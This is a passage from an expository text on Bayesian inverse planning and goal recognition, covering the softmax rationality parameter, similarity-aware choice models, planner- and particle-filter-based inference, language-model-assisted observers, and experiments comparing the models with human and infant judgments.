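When β is 0, the actor chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that it takes a best action approaches 1. Between these extremes, β determines how much reward the actor loses on average. On the long street described earlier, an actor with β = 1 and optimal Q-values takes a wrong step 12% of the time. Each wrong step wastes 2 units, so the actor loses an average of 0.24 units per step. Jeon and colleagues also allow negative values of β, for an actor who prefers worse options.

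Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, because the softmax uses only the product βQ. This equivalence also holds for the soft Bellman equation. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether an actor cares twice as much about the outcome or chooses twice as carefully. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey leave β out of their formulas, so the size of the learned rewards determines how random the policy is.

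The scale of the rewards can also change by accident. Suppose a modeller divides each grid square into four smaller ones, so that walking the same distance north takes two moves instead of one. If each small move has a reward of −0.5, the walk is as strong evidence for A as before. If the modeller keeps the reward at −1 per move, the evidence is twice as strong, as though β had doubled.

As on the grid, a lower β slows inference. On the street, with one goal at each end, a step toward one goal multiplies its odds against the other by exp(2β). When β is lower, an observer who starts from equal odds therefore needs to see a larger lead of steps toward one goal over steps toward the other before giving that goal a probability of at least 0.95. If the actor has the β that the observer assumes, it also takes longer to build up this lead, because it turns back more often.

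| β | Probability of a step toward the goal | Average loss per step | Lead needed | Average steps to reach that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.24 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.54 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.90 | 15 | 150 |

For small β, the lead needed grows in proportion to 1/β, and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/β². If an observer assumes too low a β for a careful actor, the delay grows only in proportion to 1/β. Assuming too high a β is more dangerous, because a few stray steps then make the observer confident in the wrong answer.

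### Fixing, fitting or inferring β

The simplest option is to fix β in advance, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) say is common when a system learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. Their paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead sets β separately for each comparison. It lowers β when a language model judges that a cognitive bias probably affected the choice, so that the choice counts for less.

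If the actor's goal is known, a modeller can fit β to recorded behaviour. At the best-fitting β, the average Q-value predicted by the softmax equals the average Q-value of the actor's choices. If someone walking to a known address takes 88 of 100 steps in the right direction, the best fit is β = ½ log(88/12), or about 1.0. If all 100 steps are in the right direction, the fitted β grows without limit, and the modeller needs a prior to keep it finite.

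Baker and colleagues fitted β to the judgments of people who watched an actor in a maze. The fitted value describes how those observers expect an actor to behave, and it may differ from the value that best fits how people walk through a maze.

The remaining option, as in the grid example, is to infer β together with the goal. Suppose the woman in the street is equally likely to be going to either end, and equally likely to have β = 1 or β = 0.1. If her first step is west, the observer gives the western goal a probability of 0.715. If she instead starts with one step west and one step east, the two goals remain equally likely, but the probability that β = 0.1 rises to 0.70. A further step west then raises the probability of the western goal only to 0.648, because a step is weaker evidence of her goal when β is more likely to be low.

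An observer who carries a belief about β from one trial to the next will stop expecting an inefficient actor to move directly. On the benchmark items that tested this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model correctly picked the less plausible of two scenes 96.6% of the time, while the three neural-network baselines scored between 50% and 74%. Learning β this way requires several trials with the same actor, because a detour in a single walk may mean either a low β or an errand missing from the list of goals.

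### Near-duplicate options

Independence of irrelevant alternatives makes the softmax sensitive to how the modeller counts options. Suppose two equally good paths lead round a lake, one on each side. The softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If someone adds a second path on the right, a metre from the first and just as good, each of the three paths gets 1/3. The probability of going right rises to 2/3, although that side is no more attractive than before. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and its best-known version now involves a red bus and an otherwise identical blue one.

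The softmax goes wrong here because its Gumbel derivation gives every path an independent error, but someone who misjudges the length of one path will misjudge its neighbour's in the same way. Treating the errors as independent gives the right-hand side two chances to look unusually good.

This fault can distort an inferred goal. Suppose the walker's goal is either a boathouse or a café, and the walker can reach each equally well from either side of the lake. The map shows one path to the café on each side, but for the boathouse it shows one path on the left and ten near-duplicates on the right. A softmax over paths then gives going left a probability of 1/2 if the goal is the café and 1/11 if it is the boathouse. If the walker goes left, the observer's belief in the boathouse falls from 0.5 to 0.15 only because of how the map was drawn.

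It also complicates the objection to the softmax over Q-values. When two of three routes share a first road, this softmax gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, which is reasonable if the two are nearly the same route. If they are distinct alternatives, the trajectory model's even split is reasonable instead. Neither model includes a measure of how similar two routes are.

One remedy is the nested logit model, which McFadden published in 1978. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, then applies one softmax among the groups and another within each. A separate parameter controls how much adding members raises a group's probability. This works well when the groups are obvious, as with buses and cars, but continuous paths rarely fall into clear groups.

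Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replace the groups with a graded measure of similarity. Their model, whose name stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides the usual weight of each trajectory ξ by the amount of similar company it has:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ)) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, φ(ξ) describes its features, and s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. The integral runs over all trajectories and becomes a sum when there are finitely many. In the lake example, let s be 1 for a path compared with itself and 0 for paths on opposite sides. If the two right-hand paths have similarity 1, each has its weight halved, and the probability of the right side returns to 1/2. If their similarity is 0.5, the probability is 0.57, and if it is 0, the probability is 2/3, the same as under softmax.

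Bobu and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally good routes, three of them similar to one another. The softmax gives each route a probability of 1/4, while LESS gives the distinct route 1/2 and each of the three similar ones 1/6. They found that LESS predicted the proportions of people's actual choices more accurately than the softmax did.

The result depends on which features and similarity measure the modeller chooses. If the features record only length and steepness, the paths on the left and right of the lake look identical too, and LESS gives the same answer as the softmax. The features must include whatever makes two routes feel like different choices to the walker, such as the side of the lake. The comparison also looked at what people chose, so it supports LESS as a model of actors. It doesn't show whether onlookers make the same allowance for similar routes when they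 infer someone's goal.

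## How can the inference be run on large tasks and open-ended sets of goals?

Value iteration sweeps through every state many times for each goal, which is easy on the seven-by-seven grid with its 49 states and two goals. But a state has to include everything that affects the actor's options. If the actor could also carry any combination of ten objects, there would be 1,024 states for each square, or about 50,000 in total, and each further object would double that number. The tests in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* include a task with about 10³⁰ states, in which the actor attacks a set of servers. On many of the test tasks, standard value iteration often failed to converge even after a million iterations.

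Most of this work is unnecessary, because the actor passes through only a few states and the observer needs Q-values only for those. A program that searches forward from the actor's position can often find a good plan after examining a tiny part of the state space.

### Comparing the costs of two plans

Classical planners search in this way. Given a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with known effects, they look for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the full policy for each goal with two calls to such a planner. One call finds the cheapest plan that reaches goal G and includes the observed actions O in the right order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that reaches G without doing so. If these plans cost c(G, O) and c(G, not O), the likelihood is

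Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(G, O)))

This is a softmax over two options, complying with the observations or not, and each option has the value of its best plan. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors as before. Other actions may come between the observed ones, so the method also works when the observer has missed some of the actor's actions.

Planners have no built-in way to handle observations, so Ramírez and Geffner write them into the task. For each observed action, they add a marker that becomes true only if the actor performs that action after the previously observed one. A plan that reaches G complies with the observations exactly when the last marker is true at the end.

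On the grid with goals A and B, suppose the actor's first move is north and β = 1. The best plan for A costs 4 whether or not it includes that move, so the likelihood of the move given A is 0.5. The best plan for B costs 6 with the move and 4 without it, so the likelihood given B is 0.119. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.808, compared with 0.881 in the BST update. After a second move north, it rises to 0.965, compared with 0.982 in the BST update.

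The results differ because the formula uses only the best plan of each kind, not the number of plans. Only one of the six shortest routes to A begins with two moves north, but the formula gives those moves a probability of 0.5 if the goal is A. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and argue that the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much likelier than high-cost ones and either the best plan of each kind is unique or the two best plans differ in cost. Open grids often break the second condition because they have many equally short routes.

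The tests covered six kinds of task, including logistics, kitchen activities and a game called Block Words, in which the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. A program generated the plans, and the observer saw a sample of the actions. With half of the actions visible and a planner that guarantees a lowest-cost plan, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in every problem. A faster planner, stopped after four minutes, did equally well. An even faster one, which stops at the first plan it finds, cut the time for a Block Words problem from 24 minutes to 53 seconds, but ranked the true word first in only 54% of problems. The likelihood depends on the difference between two plan costs, so a planner that overestimates one of them can easily change which goal seems most likely.

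The calculation can be much simpler when the task is only to walk somewhere. Masters and Sardina (*Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, 2017) replaced c(G, not O) with the cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal, whether or not it includes the observations. The observer can compute this before the actor moves. They proved that this gives the same cost difference unless every lowest-cost route includes the observations. This happens, for example, when the goal is due north on a grid without diagonal moves and the actor has walked north. On maps of connected rooms, the original formula took at least four times as long.

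They then showed that the observer can rank the goals without remembering the path at all. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it makes no difference to the ranking. The observer needs only

(cost from the actor's present position to G) − (cost from its starting point to G)

The lower this number, the more probable the goal. An airport could therefore calculate in advance, for each entrance, the places where a person is most likely to be heading for a particular gate, and watch only those places. But the rule ignores the path a person took to reach their current position, so it can miss evidence. If the actor on the grid walks north twice and returns to the start, the rule ranks A and B equally, and it cannot be used to detect that the actor stopped at a mailbox on the way.

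Both versions also assume that the actor can still reach its goal. Suppose a treasure hunter uses her only key on the wrong door and can no longer get to the gem she wants. No plan that includes this mistake reaches the gem, so that goal has infinite cost and zero likelihood, and the observer rules it out even though it is her true goal.

### Following an actor that plans as it goes

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* handles such mistakes by assuming that the actor plans only a little way ahead. Each time it plans, the actor draws a search budget at random and searches until the budget runs out. It then follows the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The search is also partly random. At each step, the actor explores an option with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the option's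 estimated total cost and γ sets the amount of noise. The actor's mistakes come from faithfully carrying out a plan that may be poor, whereas a softmax over Q-values treats them as slips in carrying out a perfect plan. For example, the treasure hunter may unlock the wrong door because it brings her closer to the gem and she did not search far enough to see that she would need the key later.

The observer cannot consider every plan such an actor might make. The paper's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), therefore uses a particle filter, which represents a belief by a limited collection of weighted guesses, or particles. It works as follows:

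1. Draw a set of particles, each with a goal from the prior and an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend the plan of any particle whose plan has run out or did not anticipate the present state, by running the limited search described above.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that particle's plan.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new collection in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.
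5. Add up the weights of the particles that share a goal to get that goal's probability.

After step 4, the observer can change some particles, either by trying a goal close to the actor's current position or by planning again from the point where a particle's plan diverged from the actor's path. This can bring back a goal that the observer dropped too early. Since most particles already have a plan for the next step, few need planning when an observation arrives.

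The paper compares SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, here the BST update with policies computed by value iteration on randomly sampled states. The table gives the proportion of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actor's path, with the average computing time per step in brackets.

| Task | Goals | States | SIPS | Value iteration, random states | Value iteration, states from the test paths |
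|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.2 s) | 0.86 (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74 (0.9 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.0 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.0 s) |

On the largest task, value iteration with random states did no better than chance. In the last column, the program was given the test paths in advance and concentrated its computation on their states, which a real observer could not do. This version of the softmax method ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on every task. The ordinary version therefore failed mainly because it could not compute good Q-values, not because a softmax describes these actors badly. But after only a quarter of the path, SIPS did better than the version given the paths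 on three of the four tasks, since a few actions can be strong evidence of a plan if the actor is assumed to follow its plans faithfully.

SIPS had an advantage of its own, because the imperfect paths in these tests came from the same model of the actor that it assumes, with the same parameters. On paths produced by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the task with doors and 73% in Block Words. In a pilot with eight people, its estimates were also closer than the softmax method's to human judgments.

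### Goals that are not on a list

SIPS still starts from a fixed list of goals, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of that list. Someone who watches a friend walk into the kitchen has no such list, but soon thinks of possible goals, such as getting a snack or making a cup of tea. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, modelled this by letting the observer think of goals while watching. They used a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave between 145 and 807 possible goals, depending on the blocks.

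After each action, a simple statistical model of spelling looks at the letters stacked so far and proposes a few words that would complete them. The observer works out how an actor spelling each word would have behaved from the start, and gives the word a weight:

weight = (probability of the goal, plans and actions together) / (probability of proposing the goal)

The observer divides by the probability of proposing a word so that the word doesn't gain weight just because it comes to mind easily. It also updates the weights of its earlier guesses, then randomly keeps a few of the old and new guesses, favouring those with high weights.

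Suppose the actor puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the word *pink* comes to mind. The actor then puts *t* on top of the block *p*. The letters *ink* still suggest *pink*, but an actor who wanted to spell that word would not have covered the *p*. Inverse planning therefore gives *pink* a low weight, and it usually drops out of the collection of candidate goals.

The researchers showed 16 such scenes to 100 people, who could type as many guesses as they liked and delete them later. They scored the overlap between people's guesses and each method's from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical).

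| Source of the guesses | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposing words and testing them by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposing words without testing them | 0.30–0.32 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

The combined method came closest to people when it kept only two guesses at a time, but the differences are small, and the researchers chose the method's settings to match these same human guesses. The scenes in which an obvious word became an irrational goal are more informative. In those scenes, people were considerably more accurate than the method that only completes words, so they must have taken the actor's efficiency into account.

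In scenes that began with misleading letters, people and the combined method both kept some wrong words that exact inference had dropped. An observer that considers only the goals it proposes gives the true goal no probability if it never proposes it, however well that goal would explain the actions. In Block Words, the stacked letters suggest which goals to propose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open where proposals would come from in other settings, but suggest extracting them from language models.

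### Learning the policies from examples

An observer who has watched people pursue each goal many times can learn their policies without a planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy per goal by imitation learning, which adjusts a program until it behaves like the actors in its examples. To recognise a goal, it compares each action in a new path with the action that each policy predicts, and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. This is very fast, but it produces scores instead of probabilities.

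The method can learn habits that a softmax policy models as chance. For example, someone might always walk to the grocery through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as short. If she sets off east, an observer who knows her habit should infer that she is going to work instead. Elhadad and colleagues simulated an actor with such a habit on a grid with two goals. With 20–40% of the path visible, all three versions of their method scored a perfect 1 on the F₁ scale, which penalises both missed goals and false alarms. A recogniser that compares behaviour with softmax policies over learned Q-values scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The test was easy for imitation, though, because the actor always went north first for one goal and east first for the other.

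When the simulated actor made pointless turns, with six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the imitation methods scored 0.77–0.84 and the Q-value method scored 0.57. The results were closer when the actor took shortest paths. The Q-value method led 0.80 to 0.73 with two goals and 10% of the path visible, and the best imitation method led 0.92 to 0.87 with six goals and 30% visible. These are averages over only ten tasks, and the scores varied widely between tasks.

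The simplest version needed seven examples per goal and about five seconds of training, compared with 300 seconds for the Q-value method. But every new goal needs its own examples and training. Elhadad and colleagues also kept the surroundings fixed, and a policy learned from paths recorded before a wall was added has no examples of how to get around it.

Most tests of goal recognition use behaviour generated by planning programs, which affects what the scores mean. According to *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026), the standard datasets come from one family of planners, which search forward using estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. These planners tend to produce certain plans even when others would do equally well, and the datasets do not test a recogniser on different plans for the same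 goal. Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal and tested a leading recogniser that uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point.

When the recogniser was given 10% of the actions, its precision (the proportion of its chosen goals that were right) averaged 57% if a goal counted as recognised with at least one correct answer out of five, and 13% if all five had to be correct. When it was given every action, the figures were 95% and 93%. So early in a plan, whether the recogniser finds the goal depends heavily on which route the actor takes.

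These results are weaker evidence that the old collections made the recogniser look better than it is. Requiring five correct answers instead of one lowers the score of any imperfect method. On a measure that also gives credit for rejecting wrong goals, the recogniser scored 85% on the old collections with 10% of the actions visible, which is between its new scores of 89% when one correct answer was enough and 76% when it needed all five.

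### Language models as part of the observer

Apart from imitation learning, the methods described so far need a formal description of the task, which a person normally has to write. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* instead uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to write it from a story. The stories describe a game show in which Alice tries to reach one of three trophies, some behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates the sentences into code for the layout, the rules and Alice's actions. The program then generates a map that fits the description and uses a search algorithm to find the cost of reaching each trophy after each possible action. From these costs and Alice's actions, it updates the probability that each trophy is her goal, using a softmax policy as in the grid example.

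Across 18 stories, the program's probabilities correlated at 0.927 with the average ratings of human readers. When the researchers asked language models for the ratings directly, the correlation was 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 still translated the story well enough for the program to infer Alice's goal, though GPT-3.5 could hardly infer the goal when asked directly.

GPT-4 did worst when a key could open only doors of a different colour, and its ratings then had almost no correlation with people's. Both language models also failed on a story in which a silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, a bronze one is five steps south, and she walks four steps south. People and the inverse planner favoured bronze as her goal because she had walked past the silver trophy, but the language models favoured silver.

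These models date from early 2023, and the researchers did not prompt them to reason step by step. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) cites benchmarks on which recent language models come close to classical planners on well-known planning tasks, so the 2023 gap is a poor guide to what current models can do alone. However, planning well is a different skill from recognising goals, because a planner has to construct a sequence of actions that works, while a recogniser has to judge which goal best explains a sequence that may be incomplete.

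Later systems use the language model for more of the calculation. In *AutoToM* (2025), it suggests possible goals and beliefs and estimates every probability used in Bayes' rule. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is given a goal and a belief, then compares two explanations by summing the log-likelihood ratios over the steps. These estimates replace the softmax policy, so nobody has to specify rewards or choose β. They may also reflect habits, such as a walk through the park, that no planner would predict.

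But the probabilities may then not follow from the layout and rules of the task, and small errors can build up. If a language model overstates the evidence for one goal by a factor of 1.5 at each step, the odds are wrong by a factor of 58 after ten steps. A mistake in NIPE's translation is easier to find, because a person can read the code and see, for example, that a rule about keys is wrong.

In simple settings, researchers can check a language model's inferences against an exact calculation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) makes this comparison for an actor looking for a place to eat. The exact model assumes that the actor initially gives each restaurant a 95% chance of being open, takes the most efficient path to its favourite, and moves to a random room 1% of the time. If a language model's inference differs from the exact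 result, the cause may be poor reasoning or different assumptions about the actor.

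## Do people infer goals in the way the model says?

To test whether people infer goals by inverse planning, researchers compare people's judgments of an actor's goal with the model's probabilities. The actor can be a dot following a route that the experimenter drew.

### Three experiments with mazes

Baker and colleagues ran three such tests for their 2009 paper. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. They were told to think of the dot as an intelligent alien. Goal A was in the upper right corner, goal B in the lower right, and goal C in one of four other places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and people chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

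The researchers compared these ratings with the three models described earlier, in which the goal is fixed, can change, or can include a stopping place. They also tested the rule of thumb of judging the goal by the last movement alone. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's answers in all three experiments, computed on trials not used to fit its parameters.

| Model of the actor | Goal now | Goal at an earlier moment | Future route |
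|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stopping place | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the changing-goal model matched people's judgments only slightly better than the last-movement rule, because most paths headed steadily toward one goal and every model made similar predictions. Almost all of the difference came from mazes with a gap in the wall. The gap was a shorter way to goal B, so when the alien ignored it and walked round the top of the wall, the detour was evidence against B. Just past the wall, the alien's latest moves suited goals A and B equally well, and the last-movement rule gave them about equal probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they must have taken the earlier part of the path into account.

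If the alien then turned toward B, people quickly switched their guess to B. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely, because one step could not outweigh all the earlier ones. Only the changing-goal model matched people closely both before and after the turn.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. Two of the models inevitably did badly here because they assume one final goal for the whole path and so must give the same answer at every point, whereas people's answers changed along the way. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have made people more inclined to think the goal had changed.

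In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien walk to the same visible goal up to four times, from different starting points. After each walk they rated two routes it might take from a new starting point, one direct and one through a spot where the alien might have been making a stop. If the alien had left the direct route to pass through that spot, people expected it to do so again, and they expected this more strongly after longer detours and more examples. If it had gone that way only to get around a wall, they did not infer a stop.

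The model with a stopping place reproduced this pattern. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, so its predictions were unrelated to people's answers. The changing-goal model treats a stop as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicts further arbitrary changes.

### What the correlations leave open

The last-movement rule in these experiments is a special case of the changing-goal model, so it still uses planned costs, including the cost of getting round a wall, rather than a simple visual cue. Its high scores mean that the latest move usually provides most of the evidence. They don't mean that people can infer goals without planning, and the 2009 paper includes no model that leaves planning out.

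A high correlation can also hide large errors. If people give one goal in each of three scenes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a model gives 0.47, 0.50 and 0.54, the correlation is 1, although the model's probabilities are all close to 0.5. Averaging across participants can mislead too, because if half are sure the goal is A and half are sure it is B, the average looks like the judgment of one person who is undecided.

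The results provide little evidence about the softmax itself. The best-fitting β for the model that did best in each experiment was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The 2009 models assume an actor who allows for its own later mistakes. On the long street described earlier, such an actor would take a wrong step about once in 60 steps with β = 2, once in six with β = 0.5 and once in 22,000 with β = 5. (If the actor used optimal Q-values, which ignore later mistakes, the figure for β = 0.5 would be about once in four.) Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed a noisier alien in the second experiment because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, or because the task was harder. The third experiment, where β was highest, used tidier paths. But a wide range of values fitted almost as well, so the data only loosely constrain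 what people assumed. The researchers also did not compare the softmax with another rule for mistakes, such as choosing at random one time in ten, and they list the softmax among the assumptions that future work should test.

Another open question is why people's answers fitted a model with changing goals in two experiments and a model with stopping places in the third. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable all the paths in each experiment were under each model. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also matched people's answers best. People may therefore work out what kind of goal an actor has from the behaviour they have seen, though the evidence comes from only three experiments.

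The experiments also do not settle whether people apply a theory of rational action or imagine what they would do in the alien's place, because the calculation could describe either. Baker and colleagues propose to distinguish the two by recording how observers themselves move through a maze and checking whether their own policies predict the goals they attribute to others.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

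The alien in the mazes could see everything, but in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied actors who could be wrong about their surroundings. In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spots. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which isn't there. His walk makes sense if he hoped to find a third truck, though it is an inefficient route to either of the two that are there.

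The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor plans from a belief about the world and updates that belief as it sees more. The observer considers many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, computes a softmax policy for each, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination from the actor's behaviour.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the actor liked each truck and what he initially believed about the hidden spot. In the second, 176 people had to work out from the actor's path where three food carts were. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, that A and B might be closed, and that C was always open. Suppose he looks at the northern spot, walks on until he can see the western one, and then returns north. The northern cart must be B, because he would have stayed at an open A and would not have come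 back for C. The western cart must be A, and it must be closed. If it were open, he would have bought from it, and if A were in the east, he would have gone on to look for it. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
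| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues, no planning | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The third row is evidence that people take effort into account. If walking took no effort, a trip round the building would reveal little about what the student wanted or expected. The model in the last row is a serious alternative to planning. It predicts people's ratings directly from whether the actor moved toward or away from a truck, with weights fitted to those ratings. It matched the full model on beliefs, but its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within either.

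The score of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between the seven basic stories in the experiment. Baker and colleagues made the 73 scenes by varying the layout in these stories, and people's ratings of desire hardly changed within a story. Once the researchers controlled for the story, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no clear relation to people's ratings of desire (a correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, the correlation was 0.28. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the path made no sense for a rational actor, so the experiment doesn't show what people infer from such behaviour.

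They add that people may assume rationality even in areas of life where others do not plan well. This could be why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

### What infants expect

The infants described earlier expected an actor to take an efficient path. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues asked whether infants can also use effort to work out how much an actor values something. They tested 80 ten-month-olds in three experiments in 2017.

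In the first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one figure but refused a medium barrier. For another figure, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. If the character acts only when the reward exceeds the effort, the first figure is worth less to it than the effort of a medium jump, and the second is worth more. The infants then watched the character choose between the two figures on level ground. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it chose the figure it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. Researchers usually interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise.

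The design rules out some simpler explanations. The character accepted and refused each figure equally often, so counting its choices would not reveal a preference, and all the jumps took the same amount of time. But the higher jumps also covered more distance and were faster. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness in the second experiment, and with gaps of different widths in the third, where the character never had to jump higher for one figure than for the other. The infants again looked longer at the unexpected choice than at the expected one, for 30.9 seconds against 27.1 with the ramps and 23.1 against 17.5 with the gaps.

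Liu and colleagues conclude that the infants used an abstract idea of cost, but leave open whether that idea comes from a sense of effort or from an understanding of physical force. The result supports the central assumption of inverse planning, that actors weigh reward against cost. It doesn't support any particular model of their mistakes, because any observer who thinks that actors make more effort for what they value more would expect the same choice.

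### Helping, hindering and visual cues

Visual cues should work less well for social goals, because one agent can help another in ways that look different, such as pushing it forward, moving an obstacle or stepping aside. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues tested this with the two-agent grid world that Chandra and colleagues later borrowed. Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. They judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small one. In the model, each move the large agent makes also reduces its reward.

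The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether the large agent had just moved closer to the tree. The researchers fitted its weights to people's judgments of 96 video clips.

| Judgment about the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
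| All four together | 0.83 | 0.77 |

For the two objects, the cue model predicted people's judgments better than the planning model did. It also distinguished social goals from an interest in an object, but it often failed to distinguish helping from hindering when people were sure which they were seeing. Its performance depended heavily on the scenes used to fit it. With weights fitted to scenes without a boulder, its correlation with people's judgments of scenes with a boulder was only 0.42. With weights fitted to scenes with a boulder, its correlation for scenes without one was 0.36.

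In one scene, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent came up, pushed it one step closer and went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent would soon have reached the flower alone and a helper could have saved the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help others toward goals they are unlikely to reach, whereas the model's helper acts only if there is some chance of success.

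### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments use richer scenes and compare inverse planning with newer models. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used animations in which two shapes push objects, collide and get stuck behind barriers. For each of 100 videos, 20 people chose each shape's goal from a list and judged whether the two were friendly, neutral or adversarial. The inverse-planning model includes a physics engine, which simulates how the scene would unfold under each hypothesis. The probabilities it gave to the goals correlated at 0.82 with people's choices. The correlation was below 0.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a Google model that can process video), for a neural network trained on similar animations, and for inverse planning without physics.

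The model's weakness was in scenes where both agents wanted to move the same object to different places. It identified the goal in 59% of these cases, compared with 76% for people, and often inferred that one agent was only trying to hinder the other. The neural network did worse and never classified such pairs as adversarial, apparently because two agents pulling an object in opposite directions move together, much as two agents carrying it together do.

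This success is not direct evidence for a softmax, because in the model of Ying and colleagues the likelihood of a hypothesis falls exponentially with the distance between the simulated and observed movements, not with the value lost by choosing a worse action. They also doubt that people run so many simulations when they understand a scene at a glance. They suggest that in many cases people may use simple heuristics, or a fast process that has learned to approximate the slow calculation.

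*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) replaced the moving shapes with an agent that has arms and hands. In the first experiment, 60 people saw how the agent began to rearrange some blocks and judged which of two structures it was building, or saw the finished structure and judged how the agent had begun. The model gives each whole plan a probability that falls exponentially with the energy the plan takes, so it is a version of the softmax over trajectories. It also simulates gravity, because pulling out one block can drop another into place and save a move.

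The model's preferences correlated at 0.88 with people's. The model did significantly better than a planner without gravity, measures of how far the blocks had to move, and ChatGPT 5. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and later language models may do better. The choice of β made little difference, so the data again support planning but reveal little about how random people expect an actor to be.

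Shah and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer, without telling them. People answered faster when the model favoured one option more clearly (a correlation of −0.54), and the model explained more of the variation in response times than people's own ratings did. This adds to the evidence from matching the ratings, because a rule that merely imitated the ratings would not necessarily predict response times.

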